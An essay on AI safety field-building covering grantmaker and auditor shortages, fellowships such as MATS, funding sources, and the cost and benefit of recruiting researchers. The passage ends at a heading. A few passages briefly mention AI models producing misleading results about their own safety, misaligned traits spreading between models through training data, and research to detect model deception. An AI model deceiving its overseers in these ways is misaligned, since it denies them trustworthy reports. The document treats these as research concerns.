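Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving who now works for the Astralis Foundation, estimates that between 30 and 60 people in the world decide which AI safety projects to fund. Together they hand out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the total were $300 million, each would be responsible for $5 million to $10 million on average. Hazell says grantmaking teams leave promising opportunities unfunded because they have no time to pursue them, and Jake Mendel of Coefficient Giving gives a similar explanation for much of what his own team doesn't do.

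This looks like a lack of money to grant applicants. A small charity may get no reply because nobody had time to read its proposal carefully. It may also have few alternatives, because Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of the philanthropic money in the field and doesn't fund certain kinds of project.

It is unclear how experienced a grantmaker needs to be. 80,000 Hours advises people to become experts in a subject first, but Hazell joined Coefficient Giving soon after graduate school, and Mendel says that even junior grantmakers can help shape its technical strategy. Critics complain that the people who fund governance work have little experience of political advocacy. One grantmaker, who had also entered the profession early, answered that a senior person who moved into grantmaking would leave a gap somewhere more important, and that advocates don't learn much from experience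 because it takes so long to find out whether a policy worked. The first argument is plausible, but the second is weak, because an experienced advocate would at least know how a legislature works.

Nearly everything known about this shortage comes from grantmakers, who may reasonably feel overworked whatever the state of the field. But they are hiring quickly. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled in the same period. Growing much faster might make their decisions worse.

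The case for a shortage of leaders and founders is weaker still. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports hearing of a few organisations that struggled for a long time to hire a leader, but it found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders, and no incubator that reported a lack of them. Its author had worked around AI safety for only four months when the review appeared, and drew heavily on material from MATS and Coefficient Giving, which publish a lot about their own needs, while many other organisations publish nothing about theirs.

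### What the field's leaders wanted in February 2026

Leaders of the field have also described talent, rather than funding, as its binding constraint. The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting on existential risk run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, reported a broad consensus on this among attendees. They based that conclusion on memos that attendees wrote for the event. They also surveyed attendees beforehand but published no survey question on this point, so the number who agreed is unknown.

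The survey asked which parts of the field most needed significantly more resources. Respondents could choose up to three of 14 options, and only 15% (about nine of 58) chose technical safety research. If everyone had picked three options at random, about 21% would have chosen each one. The most popular choices were advocacy, policy and governance, campaigns aimed at companies, and US-China relations.

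A leader can think technical research is vital and still want the next person or dollar to go elsewhere, so the 15% doesn't measure how important leaders think the research is. But the figure fits poorly with a training system that mostly produces technical researchers. One respondent said that most fellowships serve as internship programmes for the labs, and that recruiting experienced people who could start and lead organisations was much more important than recruiting juniors.

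A critic of the survey objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, recommended memos by prominent members of the same group, and then presented the survey as the opinion of the field's leaders. He guessed that the guests represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and said they had soon begun ranking memos by attendees' votes. Another critic listed five groups who think differently, including MIRI, PauseAI and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought that two or three of the five were decently represented.

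The guest list probably affected the survey's priorities more than it affected the claim about talent, because people who run organisations know whether they can fill their vacancies, whatever they believe about extinction. But the consensus describes their own organisations. A professor like Saphra, who has plenty of students, might have said she needed money or computing power.

### Auditors

New laws are also creating a shortage of outside auditors. In July 2026 Illinois began to require outside audits of AI developers, after California's attempt failed in 2024 and New York dropped the idea from its own law. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complained that the law depends on a profession that does not exist. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by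 the end of the month. Reuters reported the dates in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before anyone knows exactly what to check.

The skills an auditor needs depend on the audit. An Illinois audit checks whether a company has kept its own promises, and somebody trained in compliance could do much of that by reading documents and interviewing staff. The catastrophic-risk evaluations in the Massachusetts bill require people who can test a frontier model and recognise a dangerous result. Kevin T. Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people can answer these technical questions or the related ones about how a company governs itself.

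The number of auditors needed could still be fairly small. If six companies each had one model evaluated every four months, and each evaluation took six people two months, the 18 evaluations a year would require 216 months of work, or 18 full-time staff. That would be a tiny addition to the whole field, but it is about half of METR's staff of 35. The number would rise quickly if companies had several models or evaluations took longer.

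The organisations that might train auditors are small too. Fortune (2026) reported in January that AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of operations. The $13 million comes to about $464,000 per person per year, including all other costs. Nat Purser, AVERI's director of US policy, told Irwin that continuous auditing was "a really intensive ask", though she did not think the challenge was insurmountable.

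Commercial firms could supply some of the missing people. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment company that already sells accredited AI assurance. Writing in *Fortune* (*Schellman CEO*), Desai (2026) criticised what she saw as a giant loophole in the White House agreement. Her company would gain from stricter rules, but its existence suggests that there are more auditors than AI safety researchers. These firms may be better prepared to check security and compliance than to judge whether a model could escape human control. Even specialists struggle with that because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, Krywko reported in *Scientific American* (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

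Auditors also have to be independent, which rules out some of the people who know most. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many existing evaluators have close ties to AI companies and to effective altruist donors. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, advised OpenAI and later directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as crank claims, but his complaint doesn't depend on that view. METR accepts no money from frontier labs or their employees, although it does accept computing power. A strict rule against past employment at AI companies would exclude Barnes, who learned about frontier models at OpenAI.

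Painter is more optimistic about recruitment than Frazier. He told Business Insider that more company employees might join METR if there were a clear system of regulation, and that the field could then grow very quickly. Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are preparing for a slower start. Jacobs told Transformer that under their bill, the government would do some of the auditing while independent organisations hired more staff.

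## Does a shortage justify expanding the field?

Some employers have money for safety work and cannot find people to do it, but that alone does not justify a recruitment drive. The recruits might lack the skills those employers want, arrive too late, or end up building more powerful AI. The argument for expansion needs five premises:

1. Advanced AI poses a grave danger.
2. More good safety work would reduce that danger.
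3. A lack of people is holding that work back.
4. Recruiting can supply the right people in time.
5. The side effects do not outweigh the gain.

The shortage is a fairly strong argument for recruiting experienced people who could supervise others or start organisations. It is a much weaker argument for recruiting beginners, because few employers can take them on and some forecasters expect decisive advances in AI within two or three years.

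### How grave the danger has to be

A person can accept the first premise without believing that AI threatens human extinction, because preventing lesser harms is also safety work under the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour. The size of the danger still matters, because recruits give up other useful work. A reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a March 2026 article by Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving, asked why somebody with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should switch to AI. The reader had met dozens of people who seemed pressured to switch whatever their skills.

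Another reader replied that two doctors from public health now do exceptional work on AI risk. Two successes are weak evidence about how many doctors should make that move. A recruiter who thinks catastrophe is likely will want almost anyone capable, but one who puts the chance at one in ten thousand should recruit a good doctor only if she is unusually suited to the work.

### Diminishing returns

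More researchers would probably make more progress, but each would add less than the one before. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) proposed, as a simple rule, that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work. If a problem is as likely to need between 1,000 and 10,000 person-years as between 10,000 and 100,000, then each of those tenfold increases in work adds the same chance of solving it. The value of one extra person-year is therefore proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work done by the time people need the solution.

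Suppose each doubling of research effort adds two percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 1,000 person-years to 2,000 then adds 0.002 points per extra person-year, while going from 10,000 to 20,000 adds only 0.0002. People who join a neglected field early therefore contribute more. The value of an extra person never reaches zero, though, so we can't conclude from diminishing returns alone that a field is big enough.

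The rule is too generous when the work has to be done in order. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this serial depth in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), and compares it to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one storey before they start the next. If a safety method needs five rounds of testing, each based on the results of the last, five times as many testers won't finish it in a fifth of the time. Ord was less sure of this factor than of any other he discussed.

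Another objection is that a few exceptional researchers do most of the valuable work, and they will find jobs anyway. Marius Hobbhahn had just founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, when he answered this objection in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023). He argued that nobody can tell in advance who the exceptional people will be, and that they get more done with a team around them. He added that a power law (the kind of distribution in which a few people account for most of the output) looks the same at every scale, so it gives no reason to stop at 500 researchers rather than 10,000. He is right about the power law, but supervision does impose a limit. Every beginner takes up a senior researcher's time, and past some point that time is worth more than the small chance that the beginner turns out to be exceptional.

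People also disagree about what counts as good work. One commenter on Bergal's article said that most current alignment research is useless, as is most work in any field, and that the field does good mainly by helping people understand what is at stake and what might reduce the risk. The commenter still favoured recruitment, but if this view of the research is right, a system that mostly trains technical researchers prepares people for the wrong work.

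### Money, people and missing jobs

More money or more people would usually help AI safety researchers get more done, since money buys computing power and salaries, and more people can run more experiments. The field has no single limit like the slowest machine on a factory line, which holds back the whole line even if the other machines speed up. If the field's output were the square root of the product of people and money, 10% more of either would raise output by about 4.9%, and 10% more of both would raise it by 10%.

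People and money can therefore both be scarce at the margin, and a funder needs to know which is cheaper to increase. This varies by employer. METR can raise money but cannot find staff, while a small charity may have willing staff but no grant. Ideally, a funder would move money between recruiting and research until the last dollar did equal good in each, but funders cannot measure the benefits precisely enough to do this.

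Hobbhahn estimated in 2023 that the field had two to twenty times as many capable people as places for them. The lower figure covers only people who could contribute within a month of being hired. The higher one includes those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. He had no solid method and relied on his impressions of whom Apollo, other employers and the training programmes had turned away. He also admitted to bias, since he had just started an organisation.

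His remedy was to create more employers. Donors could offer groups of up to five people a "starter package" of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year of research, or at most $1.5 million per group. He thought little would be lost if a group failed, because most of its members would otherwise have had no safety job and some might have joined capabilities teams.

How many places a new organisation adds to the field depends heavily on where its leader comes from. Suppose a senior researcher who supervises three juniors leaves to start a group with four. The old employer loses three supervised places, so the field gains only one. If the leader instead comes from a software company, or is a junior who learns to lead by doing it, the field gains all four. Hobbhahn had new leaders like these in mind. He knew many people who had no experience of leading research but whom he would trust to run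 a project for three to ten people. They wouldn't need an original agenda at first, because they could spend a year repeating or extending other people's work.

Apollo shows that this can happen. Hobbhahn worked out his research plan and met his first colleagues at MATS in early 2023, and he told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites MATS's claim that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have founded AI safety organisations. MATS is unusually selective, so other programmes probably do worse. But if only 2% of the 2,000 fellows expected in 2026 each started an organisation employing ten people, that would create 400 jobs, enough for a fifth of the fellows.

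Conditions have changed since 2023. Hobbhahn wasn't worried about finding operations staff, but the 2026 review lists senior operations staff among the hardest people to hire. Funders were short of money after FTX collapsed. One reader of Bergal's article now expects much more funding from Anthropic donors and from growing public concern about AI, and thinks good people and projects will then be scarcer than money. If so, new organisations would find it easier to get funding, provided the few dozen grantmakers had time to read their proposals.

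### When recruiting beats direct work

Recruits can't help with critical decisions that were made before they arrived. Ord argued in 2014 that movement-building should mostly come early and research on specific risks later. A researcher working decades ahead of a danger may focus on the wrong one or solve a problem that mainstream AI research would have solved anyway. This problem, which Ord called nearsightedness, affects recruiting less, because people who join now can turn to whatever later proves important. He thought it plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work that made the effort grow could be worth ten times as much. 80,000 Hours makes a similar case today in its guide *AI safety fieldbuilding*, which says that an hour of field-building may enable many hours of direct work.

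But Ord was assuming that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away. Cotton-Barratt worked out what follows if it might be closer. If AI comes soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, so by the 1/x rule each extra year of work counts for more. He compared human-level AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with its arrival in the 50 years after that ("later"), and multiplied three ratios:

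value of work on soon ÷ value of work on later = (p_soon ÷ p_later) × (n_soon ÷ n_later) × (r_later ÷ r_soon)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work that people will have done on it by then. He collected guesses from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so extra research aimed at AI arriving soon was about three times as valuable, although that case seemed less than a quarter as likely.

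His other model assumed that work attracts more work, so a 1% increase in all the work done so far remains a 1% increase permanently. The calculation then uses the ratio of past work on the two problems instead of the relevance and total-work ratios. With a median guess of 3 for this ratio, the result was 0.66 (0.22 × 3), which makes work on the later case about one and a half times as valuable. Direct research therefore does the most good if AI comes soon, and attracting people does the most good if it comes later.

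The guesses are very weak evidence, partly because there were only five to eight for each ratio. In the first model, their product ranges from 0.12 using the lowest guesses to 153 using the highest. Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one colleague's guesses to another's could reverse the conclusion.

Whether recruiting is worthwhile depends heavily on the deadline, the point after which safety work can no longer help. In a simple example, a researcher spends one year recruiting two people and then goes back to research. One recruit leaves the field, and the other starts useful work after two more years. With T years until the deadline, the researcher could have done T years of direct work. Recruiting instead gives T − 1 years from the researcher and T − 3 from the remaining recruit, for a total of 2T − 4.

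| Years until the deadline | Years of work without recruiting | Years of work with recruiting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | +6 |

Small changes to the assumptions shift the break-even point. If the recruit needs only one more year to become productive, the break-even point falls from four years to three. Bergal says she has often seen people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. If instead the recruit is half as productive as the recruiter, the break-even point rises to five years. If the recruit would have joined anyway, or never finds a job, the year of recruiting is wasted regardless of the deadline.

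Nobody knows the deadline, so a recruiter has to weigh the possibilities. Suppose it is either three or ten years away. Recruiting loses one year of work in the first case and gains six in the second, so it adds work on average unless the chance of a three-year deadline is above 86%. Diminishing returns lower that threshold. A field of 1,000 people that grows by 21% a year does about 3,700 person-years of work in three years and 27,300 in ten. By the 1/x rule, and ignoring past work, a year of work then counts about seven times as much under the three-year deadline, which lowers the threshold to about 45%.

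Well-informed people fall on both sides of that line. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median estimate that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028. If useful safety work ended then, he should put direct work first. But it might not end then, and people could still have time to act on what automated researchers produced.

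In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord expects a longer wait, with a one-in-five chance that AI will transform the world within five years and a median date of 2038. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July, he still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away. By his estimates, recruiting is easily the better choice in the example. He accepts that training students or founding a research field will usually achieve less than quicker projects over the next three years. But he guesses that a person whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should choose it about half the time, even after allowing for the risk that the results come too late.

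He also recommends that the field as a whole divide its efforts between short and long deadlines. That seems sensible, since doing research now will help most if the deadline is close and recruiting will help most if it is far off. Saving money for later is harder to defend in either case, and *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that donors should probably be spending more now.

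### Whether AI will fill the gap

A beginner who needs three years of training also has to keep up with AI models. One reader of Bergal's article guessed that perhaps half of the people who start in AI safety over the next year will never match frontier models in research ability, so this reader would spend less on attracting beginners. Others replied that newcomers use the same models to learn faster, and that much of the field's work is not research. The objection is weaker for people who will work on policy or communication.

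Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. If AI took over 26% of a team's work completely, the same people could do about 1.35 times as much (1 ÷ 0.74), and a field of 1,000 would gain the equivalent of 350 people. At 90%, they could do ten times as much, which no recruitment programme could match. A field-builder who expects AI's share to keep rising as fast as it did between February and August therefore has good reason to doubt the value of training people to run routine experiments.

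The gain from AI may not reach the employers who are shortest of staff. Frazier and his co-author Bharat Chandar cite an OpenAI figure that AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days' work for each day its median researcher works. They add that researchers at the labs use models months ahead of the public ones. METR and the universities may therefore get less help from AI than the companies they are trying to check.

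Current models are also weak in the skills that employers most want. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and reported in November 2026 that none met its standard for staff on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. These are failures of research taste, which MATS Research's interviewees found hardest to teach. People who can tell a good result from a plausible one become more valuable when models can produce many results quickly.

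Safety research is also harder to hand over to AI because the model doing the work may be one of the systems whose safety is in doubt. A model with goals its makers didn't intend might produce misleading results about itself, and somebody would have to be able to spot them. AI also speeds up capabilities research, so there will be more models to check. For now, AI probably reduces the need for beginners and increases the need for experienced people.

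### Trained people who go on to build AI

Learning to find flaws in a language model also teaches much of what it takes to improve one. In 2024 MATS surveyed people who had finished its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied, one (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities and 78% were doing alignment research. MATS first published a capabilities figure of 7%, but corrected it because that figure included people outside the survey's scope and others who replied late. Counting the late replies from people within the survey's scope would make it three out of 74 (4.1%).

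Only 46% of the alumni replied, and those who had gone to build AI may have been less inclined to say so. MATS got 123 replies to another survey in 2025, but warns that they are heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. The true share who went to build AI could be several times higher.

How much this matters depends on how much harm one more capabilities researcher does. Bostrom's reasoning implies that the harm is small. If ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, a programme could send ten graduates to capabilities for every one it sent to safety without changing the ratio between the fields. A harsher critic might think that one capabilities researcher does ten times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. A programme would then do net harm if more than one in eleven of its graduates (9%) went into capabilities. MATS, at 4.1%, is below that threshold,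 but a programme that sent one person to capabilities for every eight it sent to safety would be above it.

Such averages also leave out the rare person who has an enormous effect. Warnings about AI have already inspired some people to build it, and one graduate who founded a successful lab could have a larger effect than everyone else in a programme combined. But many trainees are good programmers who might have worked on AI for a technology company anyway. The risk seems greatest when the field has no jobs for the people a programme trains, since they leave with better skills and still need to earn a living.

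### Experts who leave for the labs

Frazier and Chandar worry about a different loss. They describe friends and colleagues who have left universities, including their own, for what they call the "Silicon Tower", where knowledge of the most advanced AI is increasingly concentrated. A professor who joins a lab's safety team still works on safety, but she no longer trains students, and a legislature can't rely on her for independent advice about her employer.

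Recruitment can't make up for this if the labs hire people as fast as the programmes train them. If the nonprofits gained 20 newcomers in a year and lost 20 experienced researchers to the labs, they would have as many staff as before but much less experience. The labs would have gained people whom donors paid to train.

Supporters of lab work reply that safety staff can do the most good at the AI companies. The companies have the strongest models, and somebody there has to turn research ideas into safeguards that work in a product. A researcher there may also find a dangerous fault before the model is released, when the fault is easiest to fix. The commenter who thought most alignment research was useless disagreed. They hoped that recent recruitment would produce few new lab employees, and called that "a plus not a minus".

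The disagreement is largely about whether safety staff change their companies' decisions or mostly make the companies look responsible. Headcounts and placement rates can't settle that. Employees can fix problems that outsiders never see, though the company can overrule them. Outsiders can publish what a company would prefer to hide, but they may not get to test a model until it is nearly finished. It would be a mistake for all recruits to work inside the companies or for all of them to work outside, and the companies' pay currently gives recruits a strong incentive to work inside.

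### Faster products and lower standards

Safety research can speed up AI development even if nobody changes jobs. RLHF is the usual example, because it made chatbots better behaved and much easier to sell. Hobbhahn accepts that many safety projects have some such effect, including evaluators' work building AI agents to test what models can do. He recommends that organisations estimate beforehand how a project's safety benefits compare with this effect, consult trusted outsiders, and be selective about what they publish.

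He also argued that an organisation with less than about $50 million could not train a model close to the frontier. That is a good reason not to fear that a small nonprofit will turn into another OpenAI, but existing labs could still use the nonprofit's published research. Helping them in this way is easiest to justify when a method will also work on later, more dangerous models. A method that only makes today's chatbots more reliable may bring a lab more customers and investment without making its next system any safer.

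Fast growth may also lower a field's standards. Ord warned in 2014 that a movement that grew too quickly could lose its core values, fill up with poor work, or collapse. If all 2,000 fellows expected in 2026 had found jobs in a field of 1,100 people, nearly two-thirds of its members would have been newcomers, with few experienced people to explain why an old idea had failed.

Bergal adds that recruiters can misrepresent the field's ideas, put off people who would have been sympathetic, or give power to people who do damage, such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. Her best guess is that the benefits have still been much larger than the harms, but she doesn't give evidence for this, and her own team funds this kind of work. A better defence of expansion may be that the field's standards aren't uniformly high now. Outsiders have accused some of its members of overconfidence, and very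 few of its papers study people. Recruits from medicine, psychology or engineering might improve its standards if they arrived slowly enough to learn the subject and in large enough numbers to challenge existing members.

### Other ways to get more safety work done

Even if all five premises hold, some other use of the money might do more. Higher pay would help employers who keep losing candidates to the labs, but a general rise of $100,000 for 600 technical researchers would cost $60 million a year. If a new researcher costs $300,000 a year, that money could fund 200 of them, so the rise would be worthwhile only if it attracted or kept the equivalent of 200 people. It makes more sense to raise pay for the few jobs that several others depend on, such as research management.

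More mentoring would make better use of the people the field already attracts. Bergal thinks many of the people Apollo, METR and similar organisations are about to hire would do more good by starting or joining organisations that recruit and train others. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research nonprofit Redwood, told her he didn't know how many of them could do that work. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, wants researchers to spend more of their time helping newcomers. His proposal seems safer, because mentors stay in touch with current research. If the field had 200 senior staff and each spent another tenth of their time mentoring, that would add the equivalent of 20 full-time supervisors, who could take on 60 more people at three juniors each.

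Redeploying experienced professionals may be the best alternative to training beginners, especially now that senior engineers get more out of AI tools than juniors do. But moving them into the field is difficult. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. One employer received 670 applications for a single post. If each application took three hours, the applicants together spent about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work.

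Seven of the professionals described employers as cautious about hiring, and the interviews include accounts of employers who would rather leave a post empty than risk a wrong hire. That caution has some basis, since one organisation found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. But several employers also screened people for familiarity with the AI safety community, which is a poor guide to whether someone can run a project. A public-health worker with more than 20 years' experience said several people had told her that former government employees were too rigid for the field. Most of the interviewees had struggled to get in, so their accounts may be too bleak. Even so, shared recruitment rounds and quicker offers would cost far less than a new fellowship.

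Public funding could keep experts in universities and government institutes, where they can judge the labs from outside. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can assemble a large technical team. Public money also makes researchers less dependent on a handful of donors with similar views. But governments decide slowly and their priorities change, so public funding suits a ten-year deadline better than a three-year one.

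Slowing AI development would help more than any of these if it could be done. Rodriguez and Cox describe Kokotajlo's plan as a verified agreement between the United States and China that would replace the race with about a decade of slower, more open development. Moving the deadline from three years to ten would give a field of 1,000 people another 7,000 person-years of work without any new recruits. If 100 of them left research for three years to campaign for such a delay, the field would lose 300 person-years. That would be worthwhile if the campaign raised the chance of the delay by more than about 4 percentage points.

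That sum treats every year of delay as equally useful, but safety researchers might learn less while few new models appeared. Nobody knows how likely an agreement is, although Ord thinks a treaty between the two countries is possible. A slowdown would make recruiting more worthwhile, because beginners would have time to become useful. It would also increase demand for people who understand both AI and government, since somebody would have to negotiate the agreement and check that both countries kept to it.

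## How funders and advocates have recruited and trained people

Most programmes that bring people into AI safety train researchers. A typical recruit learns about the field through a student group or a website, takes a short course, tries a research project with a mentor, spends a few months on a fellowship and then looks for a job. A few donors pay for much of this. Most fellows seem to go on to work in the field, but nobody knows how many would have done so anyway, so the cost of adding one researcher is hard to estimate.

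### First contact and courses

University students often first encounter AI safety through a student group whose members read books such as *Superintelligence* together. The nonprofit Kairos supports the students who run these groups. Other people find the field through a podcast, a forum or a video that advocates have paid for. 80,000 Hours offers free careers advice and runs a job board. It now has guides to nine careers that might reduce AI risk, including AI hardware, advocacy and grantmaking, a much wider choice than most training programmes offer.

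BlueDot Impact runs online courses in which small groups discuss the material. Its *Technical AI Safety Project* calls the courses "the main entry point into the AI safety field" and says that BlueDot Impact has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, hundreds of whom now work on AI safety. If "hundreds" means 500, about one student in twenty ended up in the field. A low share matters less for a course than for a fellowship, because a course takes up little of senior researchers' time. A civil servant who takes a course may also make better decisions about AI without changing jobs.

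The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), another nonprofit, has an online course, a textbook and discussion groups. Students who have found a mentor for a research project can also get a $2,000 scholarship, according to CAIS's *Field Building Projects*, though many probably find it harder to get a mentor than the money.

### Mentored projects and fellowships

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, lists two programmes, SPAR and MATS, that pair newcomers with a mentor for a first project. SPAR, which Kairos runs, is part-time, so people can do it alongside a degree or a job. It advertised 137 projects in spring 2026. Engineers who need more technical skills first can take ARENA, a bootcamp in London that also publishes its whole curriculum for people who don't get a place.

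MATS is the largest of the full-time programmes. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports 446 fellows since the programme began in the winter of 2021–22. Each cohort now has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announced a move to three cohorts a year. At that rate MATS would train about 360 people a year, not far short of its total for the first four years. To handle some 2,200 applications for summer 2026, MATS had language models screen and score the applicants before mentors ranked the finalists.

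Most full-time programmes cover living costs. The terms for Pivotal below come from its own advert, *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, and the rest from cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a list published in November.

| Programme | Length | Support for each participant |
|---|---|---|
| ARENA | 4–5 weeks | Travel, accommodation and meals |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks | £6,000–£8,000 stipend, £2,000 for accommodation, at least £2,500 for computing |
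| MATS | 12 weeks | $1,250 a week, $2,000 a week for computing, and housing or a housing stipend |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | £15,000 stipend, food and travel support |
| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 a month |
| MATS Residency | 6–24 months | Salary of $155,000–$285,000 a year |

People who want to work on governance can apply for fellowships at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), fellows do a supervised research project and meet people already in the field. GovAI ran one fellowship in Britain from January to April and another in Washington from June to August.

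Few people move through these programmes one after another. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked up 647 alumni of nine of the more advanced fellowships, including MATS and GovAI's, and found that only 12.4% had done another fellowship beforehand and 11.1% did another afterwards. Clay thought the second group showed some inefficiency. A reader disagreed, arguing that one person may need three months of paid training to change careers and another may need six. That seems reasonable, though a second fellowship also takes a place with a mentor that could have gone to somebody new.

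### Jobs and new organisations

Some fellowships lead directly to jobs at the organisations that run them. Anthropic's Fellows Program gives engineers and researchers four months of funding and mentorship. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026* reports that over 80% of the first cohort produced papers and more than 40% then joined the company full-time. The fellows' research has also been useful outside Anthropic. In one project that Anthropic describes, a model came to prefer owls after being trained on number sequences generated by another model that "loved" owls. Misaligned behaviour can spread between models in the same way, even after researchers filter the data. But because so many fellows join Anthropic, the programme does little to supply researchers to METR or the universities.

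Other programmes try to produce founders. MATS now has a track for people starting organisations or training programmes because "the bottleneck is increasingly organizational", according to its *Find your fit in AI safety research*. Besides Apollo Research, alumni have founded Timaeus, Cadenza Labs and PRISM Eval. The MATS Residency, which takes up to 30 people a year, includes a track that can lead to a new organisation.

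Counts of AI safety organisations can be misleading. In spring 2026 a contractor working for MATS tried to list every AI safety organisation, with its staff and spending. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, the contractor's personal account, describes many websites that people had set up in a burst of enthusiasm and then abandoned. Founders also often work in pairs or groups, so if 10% of a programme's alumni have founded an organisation, there may be far fewer than one new organisation for every ten alumni.

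The contractor also found groups such as Impact Academy, which helps established professionals move into AI safety. Such groups fit what employers say they need better than another student programme would. A year's salary for one MATS resident, at the bottom of the pay scale, costs about as much as the stipends and computing for four ordinary MATS fellows. The resident is probably the better use of the money if they go on to supervise three beginners.

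### What newcomers learn to research

Fellowships influence the field's research because they determine what beginners work on in their first months. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) treated each advertised project as a senior researcher's bet on what the next group should learn. Garg, who had been applying for research jobs in the field, collected the public project lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labelled every project by theme, such as mechanistic interpretability.

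Interpretability has for some time made up a large share of the research these programmes support. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that MATS decided to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" and to support governance mentors. MATS has since added tracks on security and biosecurity. SPAR's spring projects also varied, with one aiming to detect and stop deceptive behaviour by reading a model's internal signals and another looking at how regulators in other fields might inform the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

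Interpretability is popular partly because a beginner can study a small public model on modest hardware and have something to show after twelve weeks. A twelve-week project on how a government should respond to an escaped AI system, for example, is much harder to design. Fashion also matters. According to Transformer, Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, has called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. In a 2024 paper that Transformer quotes, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe also pointed to students' need for advisors and funders' need for grant recipients.

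If many people learn the same method and it proves less useful than hoped, they will all have to retrain at once. Google DeepMind was already pulling back from some of its interpretability work when Transformer published its article. The damage shouldn't be too great, because people who have learned to run careful experiments on one topic can usually move to another. The lack of research on topics that nobody offered as projects may be a bigger loss.

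### Where the money comes from

Early donors mostly supported scientists who already had jobs. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls the Future of Life Institute's 2015 Puerto Rico conference a landmark. The institute also made research grants that year, and research centres followed, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI in August 2016. Funding to train large numbers of beginners came later.

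Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" between January 2024 and about the end of 2025, according to Transformer. The money went to universities, nonprofits and individual researchers. Much of it paid for research, and it is often impossible to tell how much of a grant was for recruitment. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* describes a typical mixed grant of $737,000 over two years for interpretability research, free course materials and a mentorship programme.

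Training programmes depend heavily on such grants. In its report on the 2024 alumni survey, MATS said it could not run future programmes or keep essential staff without funding from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Foresight Institute and several smaller donors.

Other money comes from industry and government. The Frontier Model Forum, the big AI companies' industry body, announced more than $5 million for 11 projects in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, an average of about $455,000 each. Britain's AI Security Institute makes grants as well as doing its own research. American federal agencies have shown only limited interest in alignment research, though this may change. Granted AI's *The AI Alignment Funding Boom* describes a new National Science Foundation initiative that will give teams $10 million to $50 million a year and lists AI safety as a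 possible focus.

The next large source of funding may be Anthropic's own staff and investors, some of whom plan to give away part of their wealth. The contractor who mapped the field for MATS described the map as a snapshot taken just before an "incoming flood of 2026 funding". Anthropic donors would make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but they would bring a conflict of interest. Much of their wealth is in Anthropic shares, which would probably lose value if a safety group persuaded a government to slow the company down. Even if a donor were willing to support that group, its staff might hold back because they relied on the donor for next year's budget.

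### How many fellows stay

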